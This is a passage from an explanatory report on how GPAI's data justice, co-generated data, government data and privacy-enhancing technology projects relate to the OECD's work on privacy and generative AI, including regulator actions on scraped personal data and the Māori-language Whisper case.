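- National sovereignty should extend to data and to the skills and infrastructure needed to use it, alongside international cooperation.
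- Employers and platforms should not collect workers' data without consent or profit from it without sharing the gains. Platform workers should be able to take their ratings and reviews with them when they leave.
- Powerful users of data should disclose what they collect and how they use it, and people should have legal routes to redress, both individually and as groups. (Two recommendations.)

The recommendations are general so that different levels of government, and private organisations, can use them. Some would be difficult for any government to carry out alone. For example, a person who labels training data online may work for dozens of clients in several countries in one day, through a platform based in yet another country, and it is often unclear which of these countries must protect that worker.

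### Sovereignty and data flows

The recommendation on sovereignty is the hardest to reconcile with the policies of many GPAI members. It would extend nations' existing right to manage their own resources to data, on the grounds that data has become too important to leave out. Developing countries have argued at the World Trade Organization that data is a national resource comparable to oil or minerals. A government that takes this view might require companies to store data within its borders so that local firms and researchers can use it. Many GPAI members, by contrast, want data to move easily between countries, and the OECD Privacy Guidelines discourage unnecessary restrictions on this.

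There are good reasons for the concern about sovereignty. Leslie and colleagues describe researchers in poorer countries who put great effort into building and sharing health datasets, only for their countries to miss out on the expensive treatments and vaccines that others develop from the data. Keeping the data at home would not produce a vaccine, though. Sharing it on condition of joint research and access to the results would address the complaint more directly, and Leslie and colleagues favour roughly this kind of partnership. The policy brief accepts that some cross-border data problems can only be solved through international cooperation, but it does not say whether sovereignty or cooperation should prevail when they conflict.

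A state may also use control over data against its own citizens. The brief says governments must not abuse sovereignty to suppress dissent, and warns that local storage rules may protect inefficient firms or extend surveillance. When the working group reprinted the ten recommendations in its 2022 report, it left out the sentence about dissent, which makes the recommendation more favourable to governments than the original. The brief's warning has support in the case repository, which lists local storage rules among the privacy concerns in several African countries' encryption laws and mentions that Ethiopia and Rwanda have accessed the private communications of people they linked to dissident movements.

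The recommendations on sharing data conflict with the right not to take part. Suppose a public database recorded an Indigenous community's knowledge of medicinal plants. Opening it to everyone would prevent one company from monopolising the knowledge, but would also let any drug company exploit it. To limit this danger, the brief proposes sharing under managed conditions, with a steward deciding who gets access. This is reasonable if the community agrees on what it wants, but the developers' guide points out that communities seldom have uniform interests and that some members have more power than others. The steward may therefore end up listening mainly to the most influential members.

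### Breadth, measurement and enforcement

The survey respondents who found Taylor's definition too broad could make much the same criticism of GPAI's, which also leaves fairness unexplained. Leslie and colleagues would answer that a precise formula would impose one society's idea of justice on all the others. This is a fair defence of the pillars as prompts for discussion, but they are less useful to a regulator. Two officials could work through the same questions about Bhoomi and reach opposite conclusions, and the pillars would not show which of them was wrong.

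Leslie and colleagues also have a reason for not offering a numerical test. Developers who look only for bias they can measure will miss causes that do not appear in the data, such as a community's lack of official documents. But a government could still count how many land claims rest on evidence that its registry cannot record, or require reports of error rates for each group that a system affects. The recommendations set no thresholds for such measures, so it would be hard to tell whether a country had complied.

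The policy brief criticises ethics codes for lacking accountability, but GPAI's own guides are voluntary too. The brief treats voluntary guidance as a useful complement to binding law, and it asks governments to write redress into national and international legislation, though GPAI could not require them to do so. It cites one official text as promising, the African Union's 2022 Data Policy Framework, which names data justice as a guiding principle, but calls for clearer collective and economic rights and a workable action plan.

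### Translations and later use

The OECD's archive lists four more items from November 2024. One is a "data justice canvas", which usually means a one-page worksheet for planning a project. The other three are translations of the communities' guide. The French and Mandarin versions, GPAI's *Justice en matière de données* (2022) and GPAI's *实践中的数据正义* (2022), keep the date of the English original. Reviewers from two of the partner organisations, AfroLeadership and Open Data China, checked them. A researcher at the Alan Turing Institute checked the Spanish version, GPAI's *Justicia de datos llevada a la practica* (2024). All three are unofficial, and GPAI does not guarantee their accuracy. Translations matter more for this guide than for the other two because many of the communities it addresses do not work in English.

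By November 2022 the policy brief and primer had influenced GPAI's own roadmap on AI and biodiversity, a field where Indigenous peoples have an important role in conservation, and its project on climate migration around Lake Chad. The Turing Institute has since included the data justice project in teaching material. A paper for T20 Brasil, a forum of think tanks that advises the G20, cites the policy brief when discussing the concentration of data in a few large companies. None of these uses involved a government changing its rules or a company redesigning a system.

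## How does GPAI's data work fit with the OECD's work on privacy and generative AI?

GPAI's data trust and data justice projects looked for protections that privacy law did not offer. The OECD's delegates started from existing privacy principles and asked how to apply them to generative AI, which produces text, images or other content based on patterns in its training data. *AI, data governance and privacy* (Bérubé and Caira, 2024) sets out the results.

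AIGO and the WPDGP prepared this report jointly. Staff from the OECD's AI and privacy units drafted it with Winston Maxwell of Télécom Paris, and the Digital Policy Committee approved it on 20 June 2024, shortly before the merger with GPAI. It therefore has governments' approval, unlike GPAI's expert reports.

The Expert Group on AI, Data and Privacy, which the OECD set up in early 2024, advised on the report. Its co-chairs came from Israel's privacy authority, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) and the engineering association IEEE. According to the OECD's *AI, Data & Privacy*, the organisation's AI and privacy policy communities had worked separately for years.

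### The Privacy Guidelines and the AI Principles

The OECD adopted its Privacy Guidelines in 1980 and revised them in 2013. Under the guidelines, organisations should collect personal data lawfully and fairly, state their purpose by the time they collect it, and avoid later uses incompatible with that purpose. They should also keep the data accurate and secure, be open about what they do with it, and let people see and challenge data about themselves.

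The Guidelines do not mention AI, and the 2021 review left that subject to guidance under the newer AI Principles. Experts consulted for that review had warned that most AI principles refer to privacy only in general terms. Bérubé and Caira took up this problem by comparing the five AI Principles that deal with values against established privacy practice:

| AI Principle | What privacy regulators can contribute | What falls mostly outside privacy law |
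|---|---|---|
| Inclusive growth and well-being | Experience in weighing social benefits against intrusions on privacy | Environmental damage and job losses |
| Human rights, fairness and privacy | Decisions in concrete cases of discrimination or unlawful data use | Parts of employment, education and banking law |
| Transparency and explainability | Ways of explaining data use and automated decisions to the people affected | Explanations that help engineers improve a model |
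| Robustness, security and safety | Protection against data leaks | Physical dangers, such as a faulty autonomous vehicle |
| Accountability | Established programmes for managing privacy risks | Some checks on a system's design and testing |

The two sets of aims can also conflict. Some methods of protecting a model against attack make it easier to identify people in the training data, and some methods of explaining a model's decisions make attacks on privacy easier.

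### Two meanings of fairness

Bérubé and Caira list fairness among the terms that AI and privacy specialists understand differently. In AI policy, fairness usually concerns outcomes for groups. A facial recognition system that makes more mistakes about women than about men is unfair in this sense. If it made more mistakes about people who wear glasses, that would be a technical problem but would not usually raise legal or ethical concerns, because wearing glasses is not a protected characteristic.

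In privacy policy, fairness is mainly about how organisations behave. They should not mislead people, and should use personal data only in ways people would reasonably expect. Discrimination is one kind of unfairness, but an organisation can also be unfair to everyone equally. French speakers often call fairness *équité* in AI and *loyauté* in privacy.

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) brought a case involving both meanings against Rite Aid, an American pharmacy chain that used facial recognition to look for suspected shoplifters. The FTC alleged that false matches were significantly more likely in areas where Black or Asian people were the largest group, and that staff confronted innocent customers and asked them to leave.

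An AI specialist might compare the error rates and try to make them more equal. Even if this succeeded, a privacy regulator would still want to know whether customers realised that the shop was checking their faces against a database, whether they would expect this when buying medicine, and how someone could challenge a false match.

GPAI's idea of data justice concerns groups, as fairness does in AI policy, and power, as fairness can in privacy law. Bérubé and Caira note that fairness in privacy law may require extra duties from organisations that are much more powerful than the people they deal with. GPAI went further by asking for affected groups to share in decisions and benefits.

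### The problem of scraped personal data

Developers of generative AI often train their models on material scraped, or automatically copied, from websites. Much of this material concerns identifiable people. Bérubé and Caira stress that personal data is not free to use for training just because anyone can read it online.

Suppose someone describes an illness on a public forum to get advice from other patients, and a company later copies the post to train a chatbot. The person did not know about this use, which has little to do with why they posted. The company would have trouble telling them beforehand, and the OECD's *Six crucial policy considerations for AI, data governance, and privacy*, a staff summary of the joint report, acknowledges that advance notice can be impossible.

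Removing the post afterwards is difficult too. The company may struggle to find it in its training data, and deleting it there does not remove what the model has already learned. Retraining the model takes additional resources. Researchers are working on "machine unlearning", which aims to remove the influence of particular data from a trained model, but the field is still young. Bérubé and Caira ask, but do not answer, whether a developer that cannot correct false information about someone should have to delete the whole model.

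Many privacy laws also require a legal basis for using personal data. For generative AI, the most suitable is usually "legitimate interests", which has three conditions. The developer must have a legitimate aim, need the data to achieve it, and not interfere disproportionately with people's rights. Collecting everything available makes the second condition hard to meet. The Global Privacy Assembly, a worldwide network of privacy regulators, made a similar point in 2023 about the principle of collecting no more personal data than needed.

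Regulators had already begun to act before the joint report appeared:

- Italy's authority ordered OpenAI in March 2023 to stop processing the data of people in Italy. It lifted the order a month later, after OpenAI announced changes, but notified the company of alleged breaches of the GDPR in January 2024.
- Japan's authority warned OpenAI in June 2023 not to collect sensitive personal data without consent.
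- South Korea's authority fined OpenAI about USD 3 000 in July 2023 for failing to report a data breach, and listed other violations for it to correct.
- The UK's ICO fined Clearview AI more than GBP 7.5 million in 2022 for building a facial recognition database from online images. A tribunal ruled in October 2023 that the ICO lacked the power to do so, because Clearview's clients were foreign law enforcement and government agencies. The ICO sought permission to appeal.
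- In the United States, the FTC obtained an order that made Amazon delete older videos from its Ring cameras, along with anything it had developed from them.

The Amazon order is especially relevant to the question of deleting models because it covered products derived from the data as well as the data itself. In August 2023, twelve privacy authorities called on social media companies and other websites to protect their users from unlawful scraping, which places part of the responsibility on those companies and sites.

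### Co-generated data and the Māori language

GPAI's project on co-generated data dealt with a broader question, the rights over data that people or organisations other than its holder helped to produce. Massey, Simperl and colleagues (2024) studied six cases in *From co-generated data to generative AI*, including OpenStreetMap, Instagram and connected BMW cars owned by the rental company Europcar. They found that rights over co-generated data were generally clear and often adequate, but that rights over the AI models built from the data, and over the models' outputs, were much less certain. They also found significant gaps in the rights of communities.

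One of the six cases was Whisper, a speech recognition model from OpenAI that works in Māori. OpenAI did not say where it got the Māori data. Te Hiku Media, a Māori non-profit organisation in New Zealand, asked who had given the company access to the data and the right to build on it. Māori speakers had once been forbidden to use their language, and the organisation objected to outsiders now profiting from it. Errors in translation or pronunciation could harm the language's survival. A speaker may have rights over a recording of their own voice, but those rights would not give the community a say over a model of its language.

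In its plans for 2023, GPAI proposed to explore whether groups, such as the speakers of a language, should have collective rights over data. The project's later recommendations mostly concern existing rights instead. *Copyright and Data Protection Rights in Co-Generated Input and Output* (Strowel and Schwamberger, 2024) proposes seven principles for legislators, covering the use of public data, shares in profits, unlawful use, information for the people concerned, correction and credit, the treatment of AI output, and explanations.

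The principles protect individuals, authors and "rightholders", meaning any person or entity with some rights over the data. Te Hiku Media could qualify if it held rights in particular recordings, but Māori speakers as a group probably could not unless a law recognised their claim. The principles therefore do not close the gap that Massey and colleagues found.

Strowel and Schwamberger would let developers train AI on publicly available data unless a contract or a law protects it. This sounds more permissive than the joint OECD report, but privacy laws count as protection, so the two positions are compatible in countries that have such laws. They list eight factors to help legislators decide what should be free to reuse. In the patient forum example, the fact that the author did not anticipate the use would count against the company, but the chatbot's social benefits might count in its favour.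 The principles do not weight the factors, so two legislators could reach different results.

If a developer has used data unlawfully, the remedies may include damages, a ban on using the data, and erasure. When the unlawful data can't be separated from lawful data, Strowel and Schwamberger would allow wider erasure or a ban only if the interests of the rightholders or the public significantly outweighed the provider's. A court would consider, among other things, how much of the data was the rightholder's, how serious the harm was, and the environmental impact of retraining the model. One forum post among billions of documents would probably not justify wider erasure or a ban, although severe harm to its author might.

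Developers would have to tell people which of their data they use, unless this was impossible or took disproportionate effort. The exception could cover a large share of cases involving scraped data.

Strowel and Schwamberger call their principles preliminary and say nobody should cite them as an argument for or against additional rights. The European Law Institute, an independent organisation of lawyers, approved them on 19 December 2024, according to its *ELI has approved the GPAI Principles on Co-Generated Data* (2024). GPAI's member governments did not approve the principles or the longer GPAI study behind them, *Copyright and Data Protection Rights in Co-Generated Input and Output* (2024).

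### Governments as providers of data

Another GPAI project considered what governments should do with the data they hold themselves. Adams, Adeleke and colleagues (2024), in *The Role of Government as a Provider of Data for Artificial Intelligence*, compared four cases:

- **United Kingdom.** In 2015 the National Health Service gave the AI company DeepMind the health information of 1.6 million patients, for an app to speed up the diagnosis of acute kidney injury. The two sides did not follow the existing safeguards, and the project led to a public backlash and sanctions from oversight bodies.
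- **Taiwan.** Users of the Health Passbook app choose which companies receive their health data. The government checks the companies but does not give them the data itself.
- **Nigeria.** During the pandemic, the government transferred its social protection database to a company that used an algorithm to identify poor city residents for cash payments. Telecommunications companies helped to find more of them.
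- **Colombia.** The government, an international non-governmental organisation and farmers' groups pooled data for a chatbot that advises farmers. None of the data was personal.

Adams and colleagues drew eight principles from this research. Four cover when governments should share data: when sharing is for public benefit, when there is accountability for the AI system, when the people concerned participate, and when sharing respects data justice. The other four say that governments should share data transparently and securely, limit the amount they share, and protect human rights and privacy.

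The British case suggests that written safeguards achieve little if nobody applies them. Later agreements between the health service and DeepMind put considerably more emphasis on consent and ethics. Taiwan's approach gives individuals more control, but it depends on people understanding their choices. Adams and colleagues recommend that hesitant governments begin with non-personal data, as Colombia did. They also found that many governments, especially in poorer countries, lacked the capacity to assess and monitor requests for data. Little public information was available about such arrangements, so we cannot tell from the four cases how often sharing goes wrong.

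### Privacy-enhancing technologies without an owner

Privacy-enhancing technologies (PETs) are the clearest area of common interest. In federated learning, for example, several hospitals can each train a model on their own patients' records and send the model, not the records, to a central server that combines the models. With differential privacy, developers add random noise so that including or leaving out one person's data barely changes the result.

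Bérubé and Caira regard PETs as promising but warn that many are at an early stage. Synthetic data, which imitates the statistical properties of real data, may still allow someone to identify real people. Models trained on large amounts of it can also deteriorate over time.

GPAI's working group wanted to test PETs on a real problem. Its experts identified more than 20 candidate uses in health, work and climate policy. They checked whether each had an owner, a timetable and available data, and whether the results would be useful elsewhere. GPAI reported in 2022 that most candidates failed because they had no specific owner. The experts could easily name a type of organisation that might take charge, such as a hospital or a city government, but not a particular organisation.

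Only one candidate project already had an owner. It would model how people's movements spread disease during a pandemic, using data from mobile phones, shop payments or public transport. Of the three others with potential owners, two concerned personalised travel and city planning, and the third concerned smart cameras for "ethical surveillance" at work. The group chose the pandemic project and carried it out with IMDA and Singapore's Digital Trust Centre.

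The demonstration report followed in November 2023. The OECD's summary stresses the importance of sharing such data through confidential and trustworthy channels but gives no figures on how much PETs improved the pandemic models. The selection process was arguably more instructive, because most of the rejected projects first needed an organisation willing to take responsibility for them and could not have been saved by better technology.

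### Individuals, groups and remedies

The joint report and the GPAI projects differ in whom they protect and what they ask for:

| | Whose interests count | Who should act | Main remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint OECD report | Mainly individuals, with some attention to society | AI policymakers and privacy regulators | Existing privacy rights, applied through closer cooperation |
| Co-generated data principles | Individuals, authors and other rightholders | Legislators | Damages, bans and erasure; a share of profits where a contract or law provides it |
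| Government data project | People in public records, and the wider public | Governments that hold data | Safeguards before and after sharing |
| PETs project | People in the data, and organisations that need it | Data holders and AI developers | Technical limits on what others can learn |

The OECD's concern with individuals and GPAI's concern with groups overlap. Bérubé and Caira describe privacy as a social value as well as an individual right, and note that privacy specialists are paying more attention to collective harm. GPAI's principles on co-generated data are closer to ordinary privacy and copyright law than to the working group's own recommendations on data justice.

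Privacy regulators can investigate and penalise companies, usually on behalf of identifiable people, but they may have no power to consider some of the claims GPAI's experts described. For example, giving Māori speakers a share in decisions about Whisper would probably require new legislation.

### Citations, people and institutions

The joint report does not cite any GPAI reports. Bérubé and Caira mention data trusts and data cooperatives once, as intermediaries that could encourage responsible data sharing, but do not refer to GPAI's research. The GPAI studies on co-generated data and government data were only weeks old when the committee approved the report, but those on data trusts and data justice had been available for more than a year and a half. GPAI's work may have influenced other OECD papers, but this one did not adopt its findings or recommendations.

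GPAI's experts used OECD work. Adams and colleagues cited an OECD paper on data in the public sector, and the PETs project aimed to be consistent with the OECD AI Principles.

Several people and institutions connected GPAI's work with the OECD's. Christian Reimsbach-Kounatze of the OECD was an observer in the working group and, according to CEIMIA, also advised the PETs project. Marc Rotenberg, of the Center for AI and Digital Policy in the United States, was a member of the working group and of the steering group for the OECD's Expert Group.

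IMDA had the most connections. It helped fund the PETs project, and its official Yeong Zee Kin was a member of the working group. Denise Wong, also of IMDA, co-chaired the OECD's Expert Group. GPAI's guide for officials, *The Role of Government as a Provider of Data for Artificial Intelligence* (2024), lists Shameek Kundu, a co-chair of the working group, as an IMDA representative.

On 1 June 2022, IMDA signed its agreement with CEIMIA on the PETs project (IMDA, 2022). The same day, it held a discussion on PETs with the OECD and 16 organisations (IMDA, *ATxSG 2022 'Trust in Data' Roundtable*, 2022). GPAI and the OECD had plenty of opportunities to share ideas, although these contacts do not prove that they did.

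### The position in 2026

It is unclear whether the Data Governance Working Group still meets. In August 2026, its page on the OECD's website still listed three 2024 projects as current, including those on co-generated data and government data. The latest report in its archive, from June 2025, covers how to check the trustworthiness and data governance of AI models. CEIMIA's *Utilizing Privacy-Enhancing Technologies to overcome data barriers for social good* describes a project that the centre now lists as completed. According to the University of Vienna's *GPAI Co-Generated Data Principles* (2025), the European Law Institute and GPAI held a webinar on the principles in February 2025, after the merger.

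The Expert Group had a broader agenda, which Bérubé and Caira expected to include considering common guidance on AI and privacy, and possibly work on health, employment or finance. They thought this cooperation could also help governments decide whether to update the AI Principles and the Privacy Guidelines. The OECD was considering further work on PETs, including how to measure their effectiveness.

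Any guidance that governments adopt will need broad agreement. Juraj Čorba, the Slovak chair of AIGO, told a panel in December 2024 that approaches to privacy vary even among the partnership's members, according to the transcript in Digital Watch's *Open Forum #38 Harnessing AI innovation while respecting privacy rights* (2024).

Privacy regulators have meanwhile continued their own work. The OECD is an observer in their international group on AI, which planned a report on its members' work on generative AI, according to the Global Privacy Assembly's *Working Group on Ethics and Data Protection in Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

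Singapore's privacy regulator and IMDA have since addressed scraping more directly, with guidelines on when AI developers may scrape publicly available personal data without consent, according to DPEX Network's *A Recap of Singapore’s First Data Festival*. This exception to consent may not cover data behind paywalls or similar barriers. To train models on their existing users' data, companies must ask for consent with a notice that specifically mentions AI, rather than rely on a general statement about personalising their services.
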